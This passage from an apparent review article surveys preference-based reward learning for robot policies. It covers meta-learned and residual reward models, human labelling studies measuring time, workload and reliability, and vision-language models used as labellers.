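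Ordinary pre-training would try to fit a single reward to all the earlier tasks at once, which is impossible if one task is to open something and another is to close it. Meta-learning looks for starting weights from which a few training steps lead to a good reward for any of those tasks. On the new task, after each batch of queries, the software resets the reward model to these pre-trained weights and refits it to all of people's answers so far. A version that kept training without this reset did worse, although it generally still beat PEBBLE.

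Using ten earlier tasks and a scripted teacher, the method succeeded nearly every time on almost all of six new Meta-World tasks. Its budgets ranged from 200 queries for closing a window to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. PEBBLE needed 20 times as many queries for similar results and learned nothing useful with the smaller budgets.

The 20-fold reduction in queries applies only to the new task. Pre-training used 25 variations of each earlier task and 6,000 scripted answers per variation, for a total of 1.5 million answers. Most of the recordings used for these answers came from competent policies, and only two of the 52 recorded attempts per variation consisted of purely random actions. The approach is worthwhile for anyone who already has such data, but otherwise someone has to produce it first.

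The new policy itself started untrained. Hejna and Sadigh also left out PEBBLE's exploration stage for every method, because they had found it didn't help much on the robot arm. They suggest this is because the arm has to reach a particular object and do something with it, which undirected exploration rarely achieves. If so, more varied movement is of little use to an arm unless some of it is relevant to the task.

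### One person and four simulated tasks

These budgets were small enough for a person to replace the script. In Hejna and Sadigh's study, one expert user, who knew both preference learning and the benchmarks, trained policies on four simulated tasks. The first task was to steer a point to a hidden target, and the second was to do the same with a jointed arm. For each task, the user trained four policies side by side, two with the pre-trained reward model and two with PEBBLE.

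| Task | Queries per policy | Time for all four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 36 | 22 minutes |
| Reacher | 48 | 28 minutes |
| Window Close | 64 | 45 minutes |
| Door Close | 100 | 1 hour |

That is about 9 to 11 seconds per query, including the time spent waiting for the policies to train.

Many queries were hard to answer. The software picked pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and the two clips often looked identical to a person, differing only slightly in the robot's joint positions. Hejna and Sadigh made three changes. They let the user skip a query, although skips still counted towards the budget. On the window and door tasks, they had the software draw half of the pairs at random. They also let the policy train for longer between sessions, hoping its clips would show more of what it had learned. They didn't test the three changes separately, so we don't know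 which helped.

PEBBLE never learned to close the window. It made some progress on the door, probably because an arm can shut a door by slamming into it. The pre-trained reward model favoured grasping the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh concede that pre-training may have constrained it too much on the door task. The comparison is also statistically weak, with only two runs per method. Even if both pre-trained runs beat both PEBBLE runs, chance alone would produce that order one time in six. No scripted-teacher run used the same number of queries, since the window task used 200 with the scripted teacher and 64 with the user.

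On the window and door tasks, the user skipped fewer queries from the pre-trained version and agreed more often with the true reward. Late in the window run, the pre-trained version showed the user a closed window and an open one to choose between, while PEBBLE was still showing pairs of arm positions that were hard to tell apart. This is probably because the pre-trained reward model led the policy to move the arm towards the object, so its attempts began to differ in ways a person could see.

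On Reacher, pre-training didn't make the questions noticeably easier. A randomly swinging arm already ends up at visibly different distances from the target, so there was less to gain. The contrast between Reacher and the window task fits the idea that people need to see a difference related to the task. It doesn't rule out low quality as a separate cause, because pre-training made the arm's behaviour on the window task both better and more varied.

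Each of four people also trained one Reacher policy with each method, giving 48 answers per policy. All four got better results with pre-training, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The method still worked with some wrong answers, but results declined when fewer than 75% of a person's answers matched the true reward.

Hejna and Sadigh then moved policies from simulation to a real Franka Panda arm. These policies appear to have learned from scripted answers, 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block. The table gives the average distance from the goal at the end of an attempt:

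| Task | With pre-training | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Push block, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Push block, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

Pre-training helped in every case, but none of the averages meets the standard for success, which was ending within 2.5 cm of the goal for reaching and within 5 cm for pushing.

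### Adding a rough reward

Someone without data from ten other tasks may still be able to write down part of what the robot should do. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start from a rough reward of this kind and let people's answers correct it. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'_\psi\big(s, a, r^0(s,a)\big).$$

The first term, $r^0$, is the fixed rough reward. The second is a neural network with output between −1 and 1, and only this network learns from the answers. It also takes the value of the rough reward as an input.

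In the run with people, the task was to open a window, and the rough reward was minus the distance between the gripper and the object. This reward doesn't measure whether the window opens, but the policy can train on it before anyone answers a query, so the arm is already learning to reach for the window when the queries begin. People's answers can then help teach it to open the window, whereas with an untrained arm, many of the first queries would have gone towards teaching it to reach.

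Five volunteers labelled the queries after a short practice round. Each run had a budget of 400 queries, asked in batches of 20 over the first 200,000 steps. The policies learned faster with the rough reward than with PEBBLE and reached higher success rates over five runs. The paper reports no labelling time. This task appears only in the human experiment, so there is no scripted run to compare with.

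Unusually, the software displayed each clip's total true reward above the video, as a reference for when volunteers couldn't decide, and Cao and colleagues asked them to avoid ties. A volunteer who saw two aimless clips could therefore find the right answer by comparing the numbers. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether early queries are hard for people, since the numbers help most with those queries. PEBBLE performed poorly even though its labellers had the same display, which suggests that hard questions weren't its only problem. The clips may have contained too little information about the task, or 400 queries may have been too few.

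Labellers didn't always prefer the clip with the higher return. Cao and colleagues show a comparison in which the higher-return clip looks clumsy or indirect, and report that most labellers preferred the other clip in comparisons of this kind. They don't say how many there were. As with the reclining cheetah, an answer that is wrong according to the simulator's reward can be a sensible judgment about something the reward doesn't measure.

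One of the scripted experiments in the same paper bears on whether poor early behaviour is harmful in itself. Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a rough reward, so that the arm scored higher by staying away from the object and keeping the object away from its goal. The arm still learned to press a button in every run. The reward model agreed almost perfectly with the scripted teacher within 50,000 steps, because it could learn from the teacher's answers that a low rough reward was a good sign. The arm also learned to unlock a door, but more slowly than with PEBBLE.

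So a policy that starts out doing the wrong thing can recover if its reward model has a useful measure of progress, even an inverted one. The bad start still slowed learning on the door task. These runs also used thousands of answers from a scripted teacher, and a person might have been less patient or less consistent.

Cao and colleagues tried the more obvious method of pre-training a reward model on demonstrations and then adjusting it to preferences, but success on the button task stalled at 20%. The same pre-trained reward worked well as a fixed $r^0$. They attribute the poor result to the switch from one training objective to another, after which the reward model almost stopped changing. Hejna and Sadigh avoided that switch by training on preferences in both phases. Prior knowledge can evidently help a great deal, but the results also depend on how the software combines it with people's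 answers.

Cao and colleagues also tested policies on a real Franka arm, but these policies had learned entirely from scripted answers. In the hardest task, picking up a cube and moving it to a goal, the version with a rough reward succeeded in 85% of attempts after 600,000 training steps in simulation, while PEBBLE never succeeded.

### Teaching a drone to loop

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) used human answers to train a policy to fly a small quadrotor in continuous vertical loops. The policy was trained in simulation and then flew a real quadrotor. Training began with an exploration stage like PEBBLE's. Early progress was difficult, and many policies never got further than half a flip, so a labeller could see plenty of movement but no loop.

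Their method trains several reward networks and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. Write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the average predicted returns of two clips, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the uncertainty in each. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first clip is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. If the predicted returns differ by 1 and both uncertainties are 0.5, the prediction is 92%. If both uncertainties are 2, it is 64%. The policy also earns a bonus for visiting situations in which the networks disagree, which encourages it to try something other than another half-flip.

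With 1,000 answers from a scripted teacher, this method reached 88% of the score of a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55% for a standard preference method. These are averages of three runs that varied a lot, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

Merk and colleagues then replaced the scripted teacher with one person, who was shown 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips. The annotator answered "I can't tell" for 64 pairs, which the software replaced, and judged 76 to be ties. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew loops in simulation and on a real 220-gram drone. A drone also learned from human answers to fly a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward.

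The human run has no score to compare with the scripted result, because Merk and colleagues assumed that no true reward was available. The annotator chose which saved version of the policy to fly. Every policy flown on the real drone completed the loops, including one from the standard method, so the flights don't help rank the policies.

The annotator had also designed the hand-written reward, but the reward scored the annotator's preferred clip higher in only 60.7% of the 924 ranked pairs. Merk and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward does not capture what people value in a manoeuvre, such as smoothness and timing. The reward also penalised abrupt control commands, which a person watching on screen cannot see, since the video shows only the drone's path from one angle.

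Near-ties could also explain some of the disagreement. The hand-written reward always scores one clip higher, however small the difference. If many pairs showed two similar half-flips, the annotator's choices would match the reward only slightly more often than chance. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, we would expect 60.7% agreement from a typical gap in return of about 0.4. Sorting the answers by the size of the gap and by the stage of training would help separate the two explanations. If the annotator's choices differ from the reward's ranking only when the gap is small, most of the problem is indistinct clips, but the reward is wrong if they also differ when the gap is large.

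### Starting from demonstrations

The drone policy started untrained, and the window policy had only a rough reward to guide it. The Freeform Preference Learning system of Torne and colleagues instead starts with a large pre-trained network that takes in camera images and text and outputs robot movements. Most of its tasks also begin with 100 or more demonstrations of varying quality. A real Franka arm sets a table, moves toast to a plate, folds shorts or puts a cube in one of three bowls.

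Annotators also answer different questions. They watch two complete attempts side by side and compare them on several criteria, such as speed, smoothness and the quality of each fold. For the toast task, they made up the criteria themselves. A single reward model learns to score an attempt on any criterion given as text.

The policy then learns by imitating all the recorded attempts, good and bad, and receives each attempt's scores along with the camera images. To get good behaviour later, the user asks for high scores. Poor attempts stay useful because they come with low scores.

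The table gives success rates over 20 attempts per method. The "overall preference" version used the same kind of policy, but people judged only which attempt was better. It received extra comparisons to make up for having only one label per pair.

| Task | Demonstrations | Pairs for the full method | Copying the demonstrations | Overall preference | Several criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 100 | 325 | 68% | 77% | 94% |
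| Plate toast | 148 | 295 | 15% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 138 | 239 | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Cube into bowl | None listed | 250 | 33% | 19% | 81% |

The bowl task gives the full method an advantage, because a user can tell that policy which bowl to aim for but can't express this through an overall preference. Excluding that task, the averages are 73% for several criteria and 39% for an overall preference, which is still a large gap.

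The starting policies, trained to copy demonstrations, plated toast in only 15% of attempts and folded shorts in 10%. But an arm that fails in this way picks up the spatula and drops the toast, or makes the first fold and ruins the second, so an annotator has much more to compare than when an untrained arm drifts around a drawer. These results suggest that a policy can fail most of the time and still produce useful comparisons for annotators.

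Results from a simulated task support this. The robot had to put two objects into the right boxes in the right order, and the 300 demonstrations included attempts that dropped objects or got the order wrong. Copying the demonstrations succeeded 4% of the time. Comparing 70 pairs of attempts on overall preference alone raised success to 73%, and comparing them on several criteria raised it to 84%. The recordings already contained some perfect attempts, so the comparisons could be used to learn what made an attempt good before the robot could produce one itself.

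More capable behaviour brings a different difficulty, because two attempts can be clearly different yet hard to rank overall. In one attempt, the arm moves the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula properly but drops the toast. People can easily see the difference, but it helps only if the question lets them say what they think of it. Torne and colleagues think the difficulty of ranking such attempts is why asking for a single preference did so badly on toast.

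The criteria also changed as the robot improved. In early rounds of folding shorts, annotators mostly commented on whether each fold happened at all. Once the folds were reliable, annotators commented on wrinkles and final alignment. Collecting labels on several criteria was about 1.85 times as fast per label as asking for a single overall choice, because annotators could give several labels after watching a pair once. Giving five labels per pair would still take nearly three times as long as making one overall choice.

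Starting from demonstrations is a workable way to avoid a weak initial policy, but only one of these three recent systems does it. It also requires someone who can control the arm well enough to demonstrate the task, and one of the original reasons for asking people to compare clips was to avoid this requirement.

### Taking over instead of comparing

A person who can control the robot might also give feedback by stepping in when something goes wrong. *OHP-RL* (2026) infers preferences from such interventions. If the arm is drifting past the drawer handle and the operator steers it back, software can take this as a sign that she prefers her movement to the robot's.

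This avoids the need to find a distinguishable pair. The operator creates the contrast herself, in the situation where the robot needs help, and she can show it how to open a drawer long before it could do so on its own. With comparisons, she has to wait until the policy produces behavior worth choosing.

A weak early policy instead makes more work for the operator. An untrained arm needs help almost all the time, so at first she is in effect giving demonstrations. She also has to watch the robot as it moves, whereas a labeller can judge recordings at any time. Cao and colleagues add that this kind of feedback often requires special hardware. It can also be ambiguous, because an operator who doesn't step in may approve of what the robot is doing or may not have noticed the mistake.

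### Who answered, and what else changed

People who knew the methods well did much of the labelling in these runs. Christiano and colleagues taught the backflip themselves, an expert user trained the window and door policies, and the drone's annotator had written its reward function. Three of the Freeform Preference Learning researchers worked on collecting its preferences, but their paper doesn't give the number of annotators. Someone who knows how robots learn can recognise a promising movement in an untrained arm that may look random to a newcomer, so these runs probably make early queries look easier than most people would find them.

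None of the runs changed only the starting policy. The comparison by Hejna and Sadigh comes closest, because the same person answered the same number of queries for both methods and neither policy had any training beforehand. But a pre-trained reward model leads to clips that are easier to judge, and it also gives the policy better scores to learn from even if the answers are no better. The rough reward used by Cao and colleagues has both effects too. A better final policy therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from asking people better questions.

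The test with saved policies and matched pairs, described above for a scripted teacher, would also separate these effects if people answered the queries. Even a simple version, with clips from one untrained arm and one partly trained arm, would be useful and fairly quick to label. If 20 people each answered 100 queries about each arm, at nine seconds per query as in the door-closing run, the labelling would take ten hours in total.

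## User studies: time, effort and reliability

Those ten hours of labelling would be more useful the more often people answered correctly. Several user studies have measured the time, effort or accuracy of human answers, but most showed participants competent robots.

### Time per answer

In the study with the four-legged robot, Kadokawa and colleagues found that people took about 7 seconds per answer, so a batch of ten queries cost about 70 seconds. That is slower than Christiano and colleagues' contractors (3 to 5 seconds) and faster than Hejna and Sadigh's expert user (9 to 11 seconds, including some waiting). At 7 seconds, typical budgets come to:

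| Queries | Time if every answer is usable | Time for as many usable answers if 60% are "can't decide" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 hour 57 minutes | 4 hours 52 minutes |
| 25,000 | 49 hours | 122 hours |

If each query takes $t$ seconds and participants abstain on a share $q$ of them, each usable answer takes $t/(1-q)$ seconds on average. With $t = 7$ and $q = 0.6$, that is 17.5 seconds, 2.5 times as long as without abstentions. Participants abstained that often only on the closest pairs, but those clips came from trained policies, and clips of an untrained arm could lead to more abstentions.

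Wrong answers further increase the labelling time needed per bit of information. If a labeller is right 80% of the time, her answer gives $1 - h(0.8) = 0.28$ bits about which clip is better, where $h$ is the entropy function from the information-gain criterion. Accuracy on the closest pairs was a little over 80%. With 60% abstentions, a query about such a pair yields about $0.4 \times 0.28 = 0.11$ bits, so each bit takes about a minute of labelling, compared with 7 seconds for pairs that everyone ranks correctly.

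The difference may be even larger, because 7 seconds is an average over easy and hard pairs. People took longer on ties in the tilted-bar experiment that Xing reanalysed, and they may also take longer on ties between robot clips.

Comparing movements takes longer on a real robot than on video, because one arm can't perform two movements side by side. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) had people rank three handovers by a robot arm, each lasting 9 seconds. Watching all three takes at least 27 seconds, but the ranking gives three pairwise comparisons, so the minimum viewing time is 9 seconds per comparison.

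Computation also takes time. In simulations by Dennler and colleagues, choosing a question by information gain took 0.4 seconds when four numbers described each behaviour and 6.3 seconds when 32 did, almost as long as a person takes to answer. Retraining the policy can take far longer. DAPPER takes 12 to 13 minutes for each batch of ten answers. At that rate, collecting 100 answers takes more than two hours but only 12 minutes of a person's attention.

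### Comparing can be tiring even when the robot is competent

The usual measure of effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they think they did, how hard they worked and how frustrated they felt. Researchers often average the six ratings, after reversing the performance rating so that a lower score means less workload. Papers use different rating scales, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The index also covers a whole session, so a session with many easy questions can score worse than one with a few hard questions.

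Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, used it with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis, for example after a stroke or a spinal cord injury. Participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. They then expressed their preferences about its speed, how often it should notify them and how far away it should stay. Each person used three methods, in varying order:

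- A questionnaire with a fixed set of options took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds.
- Free comments, spoken or typed, took 6 minutes 16 seconds. They ranged from 4 to 226 words.
- Pairwise comparisons of every combination would have required 153 answers. The researchers stopped this part after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, by which time people had answered 41 on average.

That is about 44 seconds per comparison, six times as long as in the study with the four-legged robot. The full set would have taken nearly two hours. Participants' impairments, the length of the videos and the number of things to consider could all have contributed to the slower pace, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

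Free comments had a lower average workload than comparisons on every NASA-TLX scale. Shankar and colleagues call the reduction significant but report no statistical test. Comments scored slightly worse than the questionnaire on effort and frustration, but the order reversed when the researchers left out one person who had started the comments exhausted from the comparisons.

The workload scores cover half an hour of one activity but a few minutes of the others, so they don't show whether a single comparison is more tiring than a single comment. Nobody finished the comparisons, so the researchers couldn't compare the resulting robot behaviour either.

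A hidden operator controlled the robot's arm in these videos, so the robot was competent and participants' fatigue can't have come from watching a bad policy. Being asked about every pair is tiring however well the robot performs, and a weak policy would add to that burden if it left participants unable to choose in more of the pairs.

### Getting by with six questions

Software that chooses its pairs carefully can ask far fewer questions. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, asked six per task. Their method keeps a range of guesses about how much a person cares about each feature of a route, such as its length or the kind of ground it crosses. For each question it then does the following:

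1. It draws several guesses that differ strongly from one another.
2. For each guess, it plans the route that would be best if that guess were true.
3. It picks the two routes whose comparison should yield the most information.
4. It repeats this in different imagined settings, for example with gravel in place of grass, and uses the setting that gives the best question.

Both routes are therefore sensible for someone, and they differ in something that people may disagree about.

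In the user study, 25 people answered questions about a robot carrying coffee across a cluttered table and a delivery robot moving through streets. The researchers told them what to prefer: keep the coffee away from electronics, and avoid asphalt roads. This gave them a known reward to check the results against. Each person tried CRED and two alternatives. One planned routes from the software's average guess, with some random variation. The other used random movements in varied settings, with no requirement that the robot reach its goal. The table gives medians:

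| | CRED | Routes from the average guess | Random movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was easy to choose" (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Correlation with the known reward, table | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with the known reward, streets | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Tung and colleagues report that, after correction for multiple comparisons, CRED did significantly better than both alternatives, except that its lead in accuracy over random movements on the table task wasn't significant.

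The random movements are the closest thing here to an untrained policy. With simulated users, they performed about as well as CRED on the street task because random movement covers a wide range of features. CRED did better with real people, who found the random movements harder to interpret. Simulated users read the features directly, so variety was enough for them, but people apparently also need to see what the robot is trying to do.

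The study doesn't prove this, since CRED's routes were both more purposeful and better chosen, and the ratings for random movements varied widely. But the result suggests that a lack of visible differences may not be the only problem with an early policy's movements. The study displayed routes as arrows, and two aimless movements can differ in the right features but still be hard to compare if a person has to work out those features from tangled arrows.

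### Informative questions aren't always easy

Two recent studies only partly support Bıyık and colleagues' claim that questions chosen by information gain are easy for people.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested two ways of improving such questions. A simulated arm had to carry a mug of coffee upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. The arm started with demonstrations from a simulated teacher who had ignored either the laptop or the person. An ordinary learner would treat these demonstrations as evidence about every goal, including the ignored one.

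The first improvement corrected the learner's starting belief by keeping what it had learned from the demonstrations about the other goals, setting no initial preference for the neglected goal, and assuming that irrelevant objects didn't matter. Questions chosen by information gain then focused on the neglected goal. The second improvement was to name this goal in an explanation to people and ask them to focus on it when making comparisons.

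Twelve people tried all four combinations, each time answering ten questions for each of two tasks. The corrected belief and the explanation each improved the learned rewards ($p < 0.001$ for both), and they worked best together. The corrected belief accounted for 92% of the variation not due to other effects, and the explanation for 87%.

Only the explanation reduced the workload, given here as average NASA-TLX scores from 0 to 100:

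| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starting belief | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Corrected starting belief | 25.1 | 17.2 |

People also found the questions easier to answer with an explanation ($p = 0.002$), while the corrected belief had no significant overall effect on ease. So the software's questions can become more useful without becoming easier to answer.

Telling labellers what to look at could help with early policies. A labeller watching two clips of an untrained arm, for example, might find the choice easier if she had to consider only the distance to the drawer handle.

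However, the software has to know what to point to, and in this user study the researchers gave it the correct answer. In simulations with a single neglected goal, the explanations helped at first, but accuracy later declined because people's answers focused on that goal and no longer showed how to balance it against the others. Some participants noticed the same problem. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named goal, and another preferred to balance the goals without the explanations. When participants ranked the four versions at the end, the differences weren't significant.

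Merker and colleagues also compared their results with those of another group of 12 people, who had taught a robot by physically guiding its arm. Answering comparison questions was much less physically demanding, with a score of 3.8 compared with 31.7 ($p = 0.002$). The difference in overall workload, 17.4 compared with 24.2, could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.205$), and without the physical component the scores were closer, at 20.1 and 22.7. Answering the questions may therefore take as much thought as guiding the arm.

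The clips came from a simulator because a real arm making arbitrary movements near people isn't safe. A safety filter would prevent dangerous movements, but it would also remove the bad behaviour, and reward models trained without examples of bad behaviour tend to overrate it. Anyone collecting early queries on real hardware faces the same choice between safety and including bad behaviour.

### Easy to rank but disappointing to watch

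Dennler and colleagues found a different drawback of information gain. The robot learns most when a person ranks behaviours that its current estimate scores equally. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, these behaviours lie at right angles to the estimated preference. Once the estimate is nearly correct, they are also nearly at right angles to the person's real preference, so their true reward is close to zero. The behaviours the robot shows therefore don't improve as it learns.

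The alternative, CMA-ES-IG, builds on CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that tries variations around its current best guess and moves towards the ones people rank highest. Plain CMA-ES shows people behaviour that steadily improves, but the variations look alike. CMA-ES-IG draws many variations, sorts them into three groups by similarity and shows the centre of each group.

Fourteen people used all three methods to teach an arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and to teach a small tabletop robot to express happiness, sadness or anger. The table gives average scores:

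| | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| The robot seemed to adapt (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Overall preference (0 to 2) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG was easier to use than plain CMA-ES by about half a standard deviation ($p = 0.016$), but not significantly easier than information gain. People still ranked information gain last overall and preferred CMA-ES-IG to it ($p = 0.009$), probably because they could see the robot improving with CMA-ES-IG.

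Information gain showed people behaviours they wanted less, but they didn't find these significantly harder to rank, apparently because the options looked different from one another. Plain CMA-ES moved towards what people liked but was harder to use because its options looked alike. With 14 participants, the study could have missed a small effect of quality on how hard the options were to compare.

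The behaviour was also never as bad as an untrained robot's. It came from collections of recordings that showed the task being done successfully in different ways, so even the handovers people disliked were recognisable as handovers. This may be why these participants coped with low-reward behaviour while Tung and colleagues' participants struggled with random movements. If so, people can easily compare behaviours that fall well short of what they want, as long as they can tell what the robot is attempting.

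### Asking only when the answer would change something

Another way to save effort is to leave questions out. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, let a simulated car ask its passenger about its next action, but only when the answer was likely to improve the drive. Their measure is the expected value of information. Let $Q(a;\omega)$ be the return the car expects from action $a$ if the passenger's preferences are $\omega$, and let $y$ be her answer. The value of asking is

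$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\omega \mid y}\, Q(a;\omega)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, Q(a;\omega).$$

The first term is the expected return if the car chooses its action after hearing the answer, and the second is the return if it chooses now. (The paper's formula takes the maximum inside the inner average, which would make every question worth exactly zero. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

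Suppose the car is stuck behind a slow driver. An impatient passenger would value overtaking at 1 and waiting at 0, a cautious one would do the reverse, and the car assigns each type a probability of 0.5. If the car doesn't ask, the expected value is 0.5 whether it overtakes or waits. Asking, with an answer that is right 90% of the time, raises the expected value to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. If both types preferred to wait, asking would add nothing, however uncertain the car's estimates of other preferences were.

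In a study with 22 people, this method asked 8.2 questions on average, compared with 10.3 for a method that asked whenever the car was very uncertain about the value of its best action. The uncertainty method also asked the same question in consecutive steps 8.5 times on average, while the new method never did. On a seven-point scale, people rated the new method 5.3 for asking at important points and the uncertainty method 4.0. This was the only one of five ratings that differed significantly between the two methods.

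Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule uses the same principle, and in theory either method could make an untrained robot wait before asking. But Myers and colleagues calculate the value of a question from policies already trained for many possible preferences, so a robot that has never opened a drawer can't estimate how much better it would do if it knew how its user wanted the drawer opened. Their method also assumes that a person can compare single actions, which is easy for "overtake or slow down" and much harder for small movements of a robot arm's joints.

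### How far to trust the answers

Reliability can mean agreement with a known target, agreement between people, or one person's consistency over time. The first is the easiest to measure, because researchers can tell people what to prefer and check their answers. Kadokawa and colleagues checked single answers this way, while Tung and colleagues checked the reward learned from six answers, which depends on both people's mistakes and the quality of the questions.

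On the table task, the middle half of CRED's results spanned only 0.01 in correlation with the known reward. With routes from the average guess, the middle half spanned 0.88, so some people taught the robot well and others hardly at all. Careless labellers can't explain that difference, because the same 25 people used every method. The questions must have mattered a great deal, although the simulations showed that even perfect answers to the weaker questions would have taught the robot less.

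Agreement between people measures something else. If two labellers are each right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is 68% for an accuracy of 80% and 82% for an accuracy of 90%. Kadokawa and colleagues had five people judge the same 105 pairs, so their data would allow this calculation, but they report accuracy against the target instead.

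Real agreement could be higher than the formula gives if people share the same misperception, or lower if they want different things. The same labellers will also agree more often when the clips in a pair differ more, so we can learn little about the labellers from an agreement rate without a description of the clips.

Shankar and colleagues report how often people's ratings were within one point of each other. All three clinicians' ratings of the software's reasoning were this close on 93% of items, and users' ratings of their own personalised robots were this close in 87% of comparisons between two people. Neither rate measures agreement on choices between clips. The standard is lenient, since two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point 52% of the time.

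Researchers could measure a labeller's consistency by showing her some pairs twice, with left and right swapped. This would also help explain why labellers disagree. If each person gives the same answer twice but people disagree, they probably have different preferences. If a person contradicts herself, the pair is probably too close or too confusing. Repeating a few of the first pairs late in training could also show whether labellers' standards change as the robot improves.

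Contradictions within a set of answers provide another check, which needs neither repeated pairs nor a known target. Suppose a labeller compares A with B, B with C, and A with C, and each answer is right with probability $p$. The chance that her answers form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, is

$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p).$$

When people compare three clips in pairs, their independent answers would form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) about 5% of the time if each answer is 95% accurate, 16% at 80% accuracy and 25% if they guess at random. Asking people to rank three clips at once, as Dennler and colleagues did, rules out circles and so hides this kind of inconsistency.

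Circles can also come from preferences that no single score can represent. Shankar and colleagues argue that such preferences are common, but their example isn't one. In their example, a person likes fast robots and quiet robots but dislikes a robot that is both, because it could startle her. A reward model can represent this by giving that combination a low score. Only a model that adds separate scores for speed and quietness would fail.

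The table lists time and reliability figures by the behaviour people judged. Several time figures come from people labelling clips of untrained robots, but the clearest measure of how often a single answer is right comes from people judging robots that could already walk.

| Study | Behaviour at the start | Answers | Time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Untrained | 700 per task | 3–5 seconds each | Half as efficient as a scripted teacher to equally efficient on most tasks |
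| Hejna and Sadigh | Untrained | 36–100 per policy | 22 minutes to 1 hour for four policies | Closer to the true reward with pre-training on the window and door tasks |
| Merk and colleagues | Untrained, then an exploration stage | 1,064 pairs, 64 of them "can't tell" | 4 hours 43 minutes, including training | 60.7% match with a hand-written reward |
| Mu and colleagues | Fixed recordings of a walker | 100 per run | — | 67% or 87% match with the true reward, depending on how the software chose pairs |
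| Tung and colleagues | Planned routes or random movements | 6 per task and method | — | Median correlation of the learned reward with the known one from 0.38 to 0.97 |
| Shankar and colleagues | Competent, with a hidden operator | 41 of 153 pairs on average | 30 minutes | — |
| Kadokawa and colleagues | Fully trained | 105 per person | About 7 seconds each | Over 80% match with the target at every distance |

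## Replacing people with vision-language models

At 7 seconds per answer, a person would need 39 hours to answer 20,000 queries. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) could use that many on some tasks because a vision-language model answered them. This saves the time people would waste judging an early policy. But the model has to judge the same aimless behaviour, and it may not be able to choose between the clips either.

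### How a model compares two images

RL-VLM-F runs PEBBLE's training loop with a different labeller. Each segment is a single image, and the software picks pairs at random from everything the robot has recorded. It then queries the model in two stages:

1. It shows the model both images and asks what each one shows, and whether they differ in how well they achieve a goal such as "to open the drawer".
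2. It gives the model's written analysis back to it and asks for one number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, or −1 if the analysis is unsure or finds no difference.

The software discards the pairs marked −1 and fits the reward model to the rest. Asking for the number without the analysis first led to lower success on three of four tasks.

Wang and colleagues also asked the vision-language model to score single images from 0 to 1. On the drawer task, the reward model trained on these scores output zero even for an expert's successful attempt, probably because the vision-language model had scored most training images as 0. Comparing two images avoids this problem, since one drawer can be open slightly further than the other even if both images deserve a score near zero.

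With comparisons, RL-VLM-F matched or beat a perfect scripted teacher on six of seven tasks. However, the researchers had made the early stage of the three robot-arm tasks easier by starting the gripper close to the object. They also made the robot invisible in the images so that the model would focus on the object. Two images of a shut drawer then look the same wherever the gripper is, so the model's answers can't reward reaching for the handle, but the arm hardly needed to learn this because it started nearby.

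### Similar images are hard for models too

Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by the difference in true task progress. As the difference grew, the model's accuracy generally rose, while errors and "no preference" answers became rarer. Wu and colleagues measured the same effect for SPEAR with five newer models. They took pairs of frames from demonstrations of four tasks and varied the number of steps between frames. The prompt encouraged the models to abstain when in doubt.

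| Steps between frames | Abstentions | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| More than 30 | 28.3% | 99.7% |

The last two rows leave out tasks with no frames that far apart, which slightly exaggerates the fall in abstentions. On the drawer and button tasks, which cover the whole range, abstentions fell from 69% to 28%.

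As the gap between frames grows, accuracy improves much sooner than the abstention rate. For frames 1–5 steps apart, 100 queries give about 14 right answers and 10 wrong ones. For frames 11–20 steps apart, they give about 31 right and 1 wrong, though the models still abstain on two thirds of the pairs.

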